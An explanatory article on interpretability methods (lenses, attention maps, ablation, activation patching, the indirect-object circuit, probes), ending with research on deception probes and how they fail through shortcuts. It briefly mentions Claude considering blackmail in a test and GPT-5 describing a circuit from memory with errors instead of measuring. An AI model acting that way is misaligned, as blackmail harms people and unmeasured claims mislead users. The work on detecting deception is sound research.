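Small numbers make the procedure easier to follow. Let the direction for "spider" be (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlap because the concepts are related. An activation of (5.6, 0.8, 7) then breaks down as

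5 × spider + 1 × ant + (0, 0, 7)

and the exchange produces

1 × spider + 5 × ant + (0, 0, 7) = (4, 4, 7)

The third number, which is unrelated to either animal, stays at 7. The example also shows a weakness of ranked lists. The dot product of the original activation with each direction is 5.6 for "spider" and 4 for "ant", so "ant" would rank high even though the activation contains little of it. Several related words near the top may therefore all come from one concept.

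After the swap, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6. If "spider" had been only a by-product of "webs", the answer should have stayed at 8. Swapping the animals also took effect earlier than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

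On 50 questions with one unspoken step, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Another test swapped a word in the prompt itself, such as "France" for "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents. This worked in 42 of 48 cases for countries but 0 of 48 for number words. Most failures involved words that had been weak in the lens before the swap. A failed swap may therefore mean that the lens has a poor direction for the word, so it doesn't show that the model ignores the concept.

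The same researchers found cases where a word appeared in the lens but the model did not use it. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name for another, such as "French". When asked to name the language, or a famous author who wrote in it, Claude answered as if the passage were French. When asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks.

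A beginner can try swaps on Neuronpedia. According to the site, smaller models are easy to push too far, and changing fewer layers helps. A useful baseline is to swap two irrelevant words, such as "piano" and "guitar", with a change of the same size. If this also turns 8 into another number, the original swap is probably just disrupting the model.

### A replication on an open model

The experiments above ran mostly on Claude, whose weights are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them exactly. Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment before publication, and one of them wrote *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which also reports a replication of the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, ran the replication using a lens fitted on only 25 texts of 128 tokens.

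Their results differed somewhat from Anthropic's. On some questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so the evidence that the model computes the step before the answer is less clear there. Reproducing the method took few resources, and a coding agent given the paper wrote most of the code well. They still recommend testing any new lens on questions that have known unspoken steps and that the model can answer without written reasoning.

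The reviewer judges the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them, and wants more data on false positives. The advice is to run it early in an investigation, by hand or as one of an auditing agent's tools, and to treat a striking word as a reason to test further. With the spider question, the readout suggested an explanation and the swap then tested it.

### A test on GPT-2, and the pull of common words

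One of the first independent comparisons was unfavorable to the J-lens. The tester, who says they are neither an AI researcher nor a developer, ran it on GPT-2 with code written by an AI assistant. Two checks supported the code. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix reproduced the logit lens exactly, and the calculated derivatives matched the effects of actual small changes to the network.

The test measured how high each lens ranked the token that the model itself would predict next, over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The post says the J-lens did better at the remaining layer, but the ranks it gives, 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, would make the J-lens slightly worse there too. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens had a median rank between 1 and 43 at every layer tested, while the J-lens's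 was in the thousands at early layers. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each text, which have unusual activations, improved the J-lens about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

The most useful finding was that the J-lens could score higher even after it stopped responding to the content of the prompts. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in J_ℓ, the lens's score rose, and it won at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces.

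This can happen because the correct next token is often a common one. If half of the correct tokens in a test are among the 50 most frequent in the language, a program that always prints the same list of tokens in order of frequency gets a median rank of about 50 or better without reading any activation. GPT-2's final normalisation makes such results more likely by adding a constant to the vector, which gives each token its own fixed bonus whatever the prompt (the same effect that favoured "John" over "Mary" earlier). The tester found a correlation of 0.66 between this bonus and the logarithm of the token's frequency. With the bonus removed, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, so most of its apparent skill there had come from the constant. The J-lens's median rank worsened from 2,759 to 40,992, still behind the logit lens.

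The tuned lens has a similar weakness. Gurnee and colleagues found that its advantage over the logit lens in the first third of Claude's layers came entirely from the constant b_ℓ, which is the same for every prompt. Anyone comparing lenses should therefore count how many different tokens rank first across prompts, and score each prompt's readout against another prompt's correct token. If the score doesn't drop when the tokens are swapped, it comes from word frequency.

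Next-token prediction may not be a fair test of the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens was the worst of the three at this on Claude, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The GPT-2 result agrees with theirs on this measure. They regard the poor prediction as a strength, since they built the lens to show what the model is working with, which often differs from what it will output next. But a broken lens would also predict badly, so telling the two apart requires prompts with a known unspoken concept. On six sets of such prompts, the J-lens beat the other two lenses, by a small margin on some sets and a large one on others.

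The GPT-2 tester also measured how much probability each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text. This test is closer to the J-lens's purpose, since its formula includes effects on later tokens. The J-lens again did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 units of log probability in GPT-2 small, so it gave the correct tokens thousands of times less probability. This result counts more strongly against the J-lens, but the next few words of a text are not unspoken steps, and a model as weak as GPT-2 small may have few such steps to find. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

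Model size is probably not the whole explanation. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, gives a model with 0.8 billion parameters the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("The season after summer is"). At middle layers, the J-lens ranks "season" and "summer" first or second, while the logit lens ranks them around 1,000 or lower. This is weaker evidence than the spider example, because both words are translations of words in the prompt and the tutorial includes no swaps. The decisive experiment would test GPT-2 on questions that have unspoken steps and that it can reliably answer, but no one has yet reported one.

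### Words the lens cannot name, and layers it cannot read

A lens can only list tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it cannot show a concept's full name if that name takes several tokens. When Claude considered blackmail in a test, the J-lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext". For a question with the unspoken step "photosynthesis", the closest token it showed was "phot". Someone who searches readouts for the full word would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the concept was absent.

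The concepts a lens can show therefore depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the Qwen replication found phrases such as "what does it mean" in the readouts for ambiguous text, for example after a line of verse that at first looks like prose. The reviewer calls this finding preliminary. A lens on a model with a mostly English vocabulary could miss the same state because no single token expresses it.

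Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for words that span several tokens. Claude writes short passages that lead up to a chosen word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages, subtract the average for all other words, and adjust for the directions in which activations vary most in general. This gives a single direction for the whole word. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got sharply worse as words got longer. But the user has to choose the vocabulary in advance, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model. Like the tuned lens, the template lens also sometimes skips ahead to the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses the same problem.

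J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether they contain such content but the lens fails to detect it.

One proposed improvement, the R-lens, changes how the derivatives are calculated. *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* reports that the R-lens produces far fewer meaningless tokens at early layers and that its advantage over the J-lens grows with model size. The R-lens sometimes finds concepts that the J-lens doesn't show at any layer, which suggests that at least part of the noise comes from the J-lens itself.

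The J++ lens, which Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* presented on 15 October 2026 as a "Better Jacobian Lens", builds on the same idea. Petrowitsch and colleagues credit it to Ayonrinde and Lindsey and describe how it works. The ordinary J-lens averages over tokens at which the model is doing very different things, so the J++ lens first sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian, J_ℓ,i, for each. It then combines them:

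J++_ℓ = w_1 J_ℓ,1 + w_2 J_ℓ,2 + … + w_8 J_ℓ,8

The fitting procedure chooses the eight weights so that the lens finds the unspoken step in a set of practice questions. For example, when the question is how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should show "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The backward pass is also modified, as in the R-lens, to keep noise from building up across layers. The result is again one matrix per layer, so it uses as much memory as the J-lens and is just as fast to use.

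The J++ lens is harder to evaluate than the J-lens because it is fitted to practice questions of the same kind used to test it. Finding "heart" therefore shows only that the fitting worked. Finding "spider" is a real test of the J-lens, which never uses a correct answer during fitting. A fair comparison needs new questions, preferably about types of unspoken steps that the practice set did not contain.

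## Finding which parts of the model an answer depends on

On the prompt about John and Mary, a lens might show "Mary" reaching the top of the list in the last few layers. It would not show which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads put it there, or which earlier words those heads copied from. Most newcomers look for this in an attention map, a picture of how much each token attends to the tokens before it.

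### Reading an attention map

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) introduced BertViz, a free tool that draws lines between tokens, with heavier lines for larger attention weights. One view shows selected heads, another shows thumbnails of every head in every layer, and a third shows the query and key numbers used to compute each weight. Some heads in GPT-2 small have an obvious pattern. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) gives the example of layer 4, head 11, which attends mainly to the previous token.

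If a head's attention weight from the last token to "Mary" is 0.6, the value vector at "Mary" is multiplied by 0.6 in that head's weighted average. The weight does not show what later layers do with the result.

BertViz shows one text at a time, which can give a narrow idea of what a head does. HeadVis, a newer tool from Anthropic, collects the texts on which a head attends most strongly. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviors. It links each line break to an earlier one, joins the pieces of long words, and connects "776" to "1" in the year 1776. Someone who tested it only on dates would have missed the first two behaviors and called it a date head. When the researchers tried one year after another, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, so it doesn't handle all years either.

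In June 2026, Neuronpedia added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). A finder ranks heads by scores such as the induction score, which is high for heads that help the model repeat a sequence it has already seen. The hosted version is easier for beginners because the code in Anthropic's *headvis* is an unmaintained reference copy.

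### Why a strong weight may not matter

The heaviest lines in an attention map often lead to the first token, whatever it is. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports that in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small, tokens in the second half of 40-token texts gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports almost 80% for Llama 405B on a typical prompt.

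A head's weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its attention somewhere. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token in Llama 3 8B has a much smaller value vector than other tokens, so a head that attends to it adds little to the residual stream. The pattern also appears when the input is a random string of tokens. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, which is close to an "off" setting.

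The same problem affects any comparison of weights. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) points out that a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2, while a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1 contributes 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead. Length is a better guide, but a long vector may still not affect the answer if no later component uses it or a later layer cancels it.

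An attention map can also mislead because it labels each position with its original token, even when an earlier head has copied other information there. In one text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues saw a head attend from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to a country that didn't fit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

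### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about these maps in older networks. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that classify texts or answer questions. Most of these models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which processes words in sequence. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high attention weights should also score high on other measures of importance, and moving the attention to other words should change the prediction.

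Attention did not consistently agree with a derivative-based measure of each word's importance, and changing it did not consistently change the prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In one negative review, the model attended to "waste", but the researchers could move most of the attention to "was" and get practically the same prediction. One exception was a model that detected diabetes in hospital notes. Changing its attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

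Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights for each text separately, after training, and left the rest of the model unchanged. This proves that other weights can produce the same output, but not that a trained model would ever use them.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply also added a missing baseline, a model forced to attend equally to every word. On one news task, this lowered the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so changing the attention on such a task would hardly be expected to matter. On the diabetes task, the score fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

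They then trained whole models to make the original predictions with different attention. This worked, although the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's examples. To see whether the new weights were as informative, they passed them to a simple classifier that reads each word in isolation:

| Weights given to the simple classifier | F1 on diabetes notes |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 |
| From the model with altered attention | 0.503 |
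| From the original model | 0.753 |

So the original attention weights did carry information about which words matter. Both sides came to accept that very different weights can support the same prediction, so an attention map can't be read as the only true account of how the model reached it. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones, which match the model's computation, and an attention map can be plausible without being faithful.

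The dispute did not settle how useful attention maps are in transformers, where dozens of heads act in sequence and the residual stream carries information past them. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites later work in which transformer attention followed sentence grammar, which suggests that maps are better at describing a head's general behavior than at explaining one answer. To explain single answers, the field has moved from looking at heads to altering them. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) calls this change a paradigm shift.

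### Ablation

The simplest alteration is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and measuring the effect on the answer. The user has to choose what replaces that contribution, and the choice can change the result.

Suppose part of a head's output is a single number. It is 7 when the answer is "Mary" and 3 when the answer is "John", and the two cases are equally common. The average of 5 is a constant that later layers have come to expect, and the 2 above or below it tells them which name to write. On a "Mary" prompt the options are:

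| Replacement | New value | What the later layers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The name and the constant |
| Mean over many prompts | 5 | The name |
| Value from a "John" prompt | 3 | The name, with the opposite name in its place |

Setting the number to zero may do a lot of damage that has nothing to do with names. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and used means instead. They took the means from sentences with three unrelated names, such as one in which Anna and Tom go to the store and Paul gives someone a drink. The original sentences all repeat one name, and averaging over them would have preserved that clue. The researchers also averaged each sentence template separately so that the means kept grammatical information about each position.

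An ablation also needs a comparison with removing something irrelevant. Ran-Milo and colleagues made this comparison when studying why GPT-2 attends to the first position. They zeroed three columns of each key matrix that mattered according to their theory, and attention to the first position fell from 56% to 37%. Zeroing three random columns left it at 56%. They also found that this attention depends on the position rather than the word there. Blanking out the first token's embedding had almost no effect, but replacing the first position's positional vector with the second's reduced attention to the first position to about 2%.

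### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another, as the earlier hook did with the capitals of Austria and Australia, so the inserted value is one the model really produces. The procedure starts with two prompts that differ only in the fact under study and have the same number of tokens:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"
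- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"

The user runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the corrupted prompt without changes, and finally runs the corrupted prompt again with one activation copied in from the clean run. Each run gives a logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The share of the gap that the patch closes is

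recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean run gives 3.0, the corrupted run −2.0 and the patched run 1.5, then

recovery = (1.5 − (−2.0)) / (3.0 − (−2.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.70

The patch has closed 70% of the gap, and the model now prefers "Mary". This does not mean that the component contains 70% of the information. Recoveries for different components do not have to add up to 100%, because several components may carry the same information or work only together. A single recovery can also be negative or greater than 100%.

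Some high recovery values are guaranteed. The two prompts differ only at the third name, the giver, so copying the embedding there turns the corrupted run into the clean one and gives a recovery of exactly 1. Copying the last token's vector after the final layer also gives 1, because the logits depend on nothing else. A sweep over every layer and position shows where, between these two points, the information leaves the third name and where it reaches the last token. For the residual stream of GPT-2 small and a prompt of 17 tokens, that takes 12 × 17 = 204 runs. Patching every head at every position takes 2,448. For larger searches, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends attribution patching, which estimates the effects quickly. The user then confirms the best candidates with real patches.

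The direction of copying also matters. Suppose two heads both signal that "John" occurs twice, and a later head needs only one of the signals. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still supplies the signal. If the later head needs both signals, copying one clean activation into the corrupted run doesn't restore the answer, but copying one corrupted activation into the clean run disrupts it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the method for non-experts, advises that if a clean activation has no effect in the other run, the relevant information was elsewhere. That advice fails when the later head needs both signals, so it is worth patching in both directions.

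The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests. Swapping the giver, as above, tests how the model keeps track of who gave the drink. Replacing all three names with new ones also removes information about which names are available. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this to multiple-choice questions, using one kind of corrupted prompt that changes the letter of the correct option and another that changes its content.

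*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, suggests an easy way to check the code by confirming that a run with no patches reproduces the original probability exactly. Its interpretation is less careful, because it treats any change in behaviour as evidence that a component is causally involved, and almost any large enough disturbance changes behaviour somewhat. *Agentic Large Language Models* goes further and credits patching with "rigorous causal proof". A patch does prove that a particular replacement had a particular effect on the prompts tested, but showing that the component normally does the same job requires separate tests.

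### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known use of these methods is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. They generated sentences like the one about John and Mary from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. The model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and writing the other. The researchers proposed that 26 heads perform most of this computation. Together, these heads form a circuit, a part of the model that carries out a particular behaviour.

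| Class of heads | Position | Role when "John" occurs twice |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | After the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one token forward |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to the token after the first "John" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | Last token | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
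| Name mover | Last token | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last token | Take over when the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant that changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later components. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10, counting from zero, that directly raise the score of "Mary". To test whether these heads copy names in general, they simulated full attention to a name. That name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. By patching the routes into these name movers, the researchers found the S-inhibition heads, and by going back another step, they found the heads that detect repetition.

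To measure faithfulness, they replaced the output of every component outside the circuit with its mean, except for the MLPs, which they left intact. The correct name's average lead fell from 3.56 logits to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is weaker evidence for the circuit than it seems, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, within 0.1 logits.

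A stricter test removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. If the circuit were complete, the two should have deteriorated similarly. They did when the heads were chosen at random, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left the two up to 3.09 logits apart, almost as much as the original lead, so the circuit is incomplete.

The circuit did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

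Wang and colleagues guessed that negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it has a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context, the head lowers that word's score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) showed that faithfulness scores depend heavily on small choices in how the rest of the model is ablated. The circuit's 87% score is therefore specific to how it was tested. Automated methods for finding circuits have the same problem.

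The circuit is so well known that a coding assistant may describe it from memory without measuring anything. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 lists the main classes of heads but credits the work to Anthropic rather than to researchers at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. The answer also describes the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the wrong name's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they redirect the name movers. A beginner who asks an assistant to reproduce the circuit can ask for the patching results and the code that computed them, to check that the assistant ran the measurements.

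### Compensation by other components

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%, because the backup heads made up for nearly all of the loss. Only four of the eight most important backup heads had closely resembled name movers before the removal.

The researchers suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model and so encourages it to develop backups. That cannot be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found similar compensation in models trained without dropout. Researchers can avoid the problem by holding the other heads at their original values while removing the one under study, which measures its direct effect without letting the others adjust. Removing several similar heads together also helps, but in this case it would have missed the backups.

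### States the model never normally enters

In the ablation example, the head's output was always 7 or 3, so the mean of 5 was a value that later layers had never received. If a later component writes "Mary" whenever the number is above 4, mean ablation leaves the answer unchanged and the head appears not to matter. Copying in the 3 from a "John" prompt would change the answer and show that the head does matter.

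Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Each activation is realistic by itself, but the patched run combines an activation from one sentence with activations from another, and that combination might not occur with any real prompt. Using closely matched prompts helps, as does running a control patch from a sentence with the same answer, such as one in which the pair went to the school. If the control patch also shifts the logit difference substantially, disruption probably caused much of the original effect.

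### Patching part of an activation

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction within an activation to test whether that direction represents a concept. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" in Claude was one such intervention. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a normally dormant pathway.

A case with two numbers shows how. The first number is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but no later layer reads it. The second number would raise the score of "Mary" if it were positive, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The clean activation is then (1, 0) and the corrupted one is (−1, 0). Copying the whole clean activation has no effect, since the second number stays at 0. Now suppose the user patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1). Moving the corrupted activation along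 the diagonal until it matches the clean one in that direction gives

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, and the model answers "Mary". The diagonal looks like the model's representation of the name, but it combines the first number, which carries the information but isn't used, with the second, which can change the answer but doesn't carry the information. A search for the direction with the largest effect can easily pick such a mixture. Makelov and colleagues reported examples in the indirect-object task and in factual recall.

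Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in a reply that the definition is too broad, because sensible explanations can also count as illusions. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides agree that the mechanism is possible but disagree about how often it misleads anyone. A user can check for an illusion by also patching the whole activation. In the example, patching the diagonal alone changes the answer but patching the full activation does not, which is a strong sign that the patch has opened a route the model doesn't normally use.

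## Testing whether a piece of information is present

Before patching a single direction, a researcher has to find it, usually by training a probe (a small classifier) on examples labelled with a property, such as whether a statement is true or whether the assistant is lying.

### Building a probe

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a single graphics card. They took 306 true facts and cut the last five words from each, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. They then placed each shortened fact in two conversations. The system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant replies with the same shortened fact, such as "The planet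 Pluto was reclassified as".

They then ran the model and saved the residual stream only at the reply's tokens, because a probe trained on the system prompt's tokens could have just picked up the word "deceptive". A probe can use the reply's last token or the average over all its tokens, and the better choice depends on the data. In another test, replies that agreed with a user's false claim differed from honest ones mainly in the final word, and probes on the last token did best.

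The researchers chose a layer by cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the training examples and scoring the remaining fifth. They kept both versions of each fact on the same side of the split. Layer 12 of 32 did best. Choosing the layer by its score on the final test would have made that score too optimistic.

Finally, they fitted the probes and tested them on held-out facts and on scenarios written by other researchers. The second test is more important because the held-out facts come from the same set as the training examples and share its quirks.

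### Two ways to fit the direction

The simplest probe is the difference of means. If μ₁ is the average activation over the deceptive examples and μ₀ the average over the honest ones, then

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

score(x) = θ · x

where x is the activation of a new example and a higher score means "more deceptive". Logistic regression instead searches for a vector w and a constant b that give the correct labels a high probability:

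p(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Its training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which helps to choose among the many directions that separate a small training set perfectly.

The two methods can disagree when some other property also varies in the data, as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to an activation for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one. It also adds (2, 2) if the statement is about Europe and (−2, −2) if it isn't:

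| | About Europe | Not about Europe |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

The average true activation is (1, 0) and the average false one is (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the direction of truth. But it classifies badly, giving the false statement about Europe a score of 2 and the true statement about somewhere else a score of −2. Logistic regression finds a direction proportional to (1, −1), which cancels the effect of whether a statement is about Europe and separates the true statements from the false ones perfectly.

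The ranking reverses when the goal is to change the model. Adding the difference of means, (2, 0), to the activation of the false statement about Europe turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), the activation of the true one. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (2, 1), which represents truth but halves the Europe component. Researchers who plan to intervene later therefore often prefer the difference of means.

Marks and Tegmark compared two probes, difference of means and logistic regression, on Llama 2 13B. They fitted both to statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the model's activations on false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model judged the false statements as it judges true ones, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter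 version, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on agreement with false claims, logistic regression did better.

Measuring the angle between the two directions is an easy way to check whether the choice matters in a given case. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction) for compassion in a Llama model, but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more.

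### Control tasks

A powerful enough classifier can learn a task from almost any input that identifies the examples, so its accuracy may be weak evidence about the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to label each word's part of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

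selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo's first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, first layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units instead of 1,000 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The first three probes are equally accurate, but the large network learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers, because the first layer's slightly higher accuracy is perhaps only due to it making individual words easier to recognise.

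Later researchers questioned the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives a word such as "love" the same label every time, while in real text it can be a noun or a verb, so the control rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that a probe may predict random labels partly because the model's activations identify the word, so the control score does not isolate what the probe itself learned.

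The control also needs something that recurs between training and test. If every example is a different sentence with its own random label, any probe will score about 50% on new sentences, so the control is uninformative. A better control measures how well a probe can score using only a shortcut in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer directly when patched in. Early positions worked more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore also trained control probes on the real labels after shuffling them among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the control probes by about 0.28 AUROC in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

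AUROC is the usual metric for probes. For a deception probe, it is the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score honest examples higher.

### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, trained the best-known deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One used the pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts that Bajwa and Poesio later copied. They also tried probes on sparse-autoencoder features, but logistic regression on the activations worked best. They reported that this method detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released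 code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe detected 73.2% of deceptive replies.

The scores of Bajwa and Poesio's probes depended heavily on the test. The best AUROC was 1.000 on held-out facts. It was 0.992 on scenarios where, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies have identical words and only the system prompt differs. It was 0.706 on role-play scenarios where the prompt is the same and the replies differ. The Apollo probe had reached 0.964 on those role-play scenarios. Bajwa and Poesio think the gap is due to their smaller model, but they did not test a larger one.

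Such drops may occur partly because the probe detects the instruction to deceive instead of the deception. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that Gemma 3 models told to give false answers still answered correctly in 29% to 41% of the examples labeled deceptive. For the 27-billion-parameter version, the probe separated these correct answers from honest examples with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for false answers. Stricter labels can avoid this problem. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the dataset Liars' Bench counts an instructed reply as a lie only if the model answers incorrectly about something it otherwise gets right.

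von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other shortcuts. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther. At first, the true answers followed the assistant's prompt and the false ones followed the character's, so a probe could succeed by telling the prompts apart. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, they asked for sums in a particular format and paired a correct answer in the wrong brackets with an incorrect answer in the right ones.

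| What the probe was trained on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or deceptive | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Facts, including questions that demand a wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

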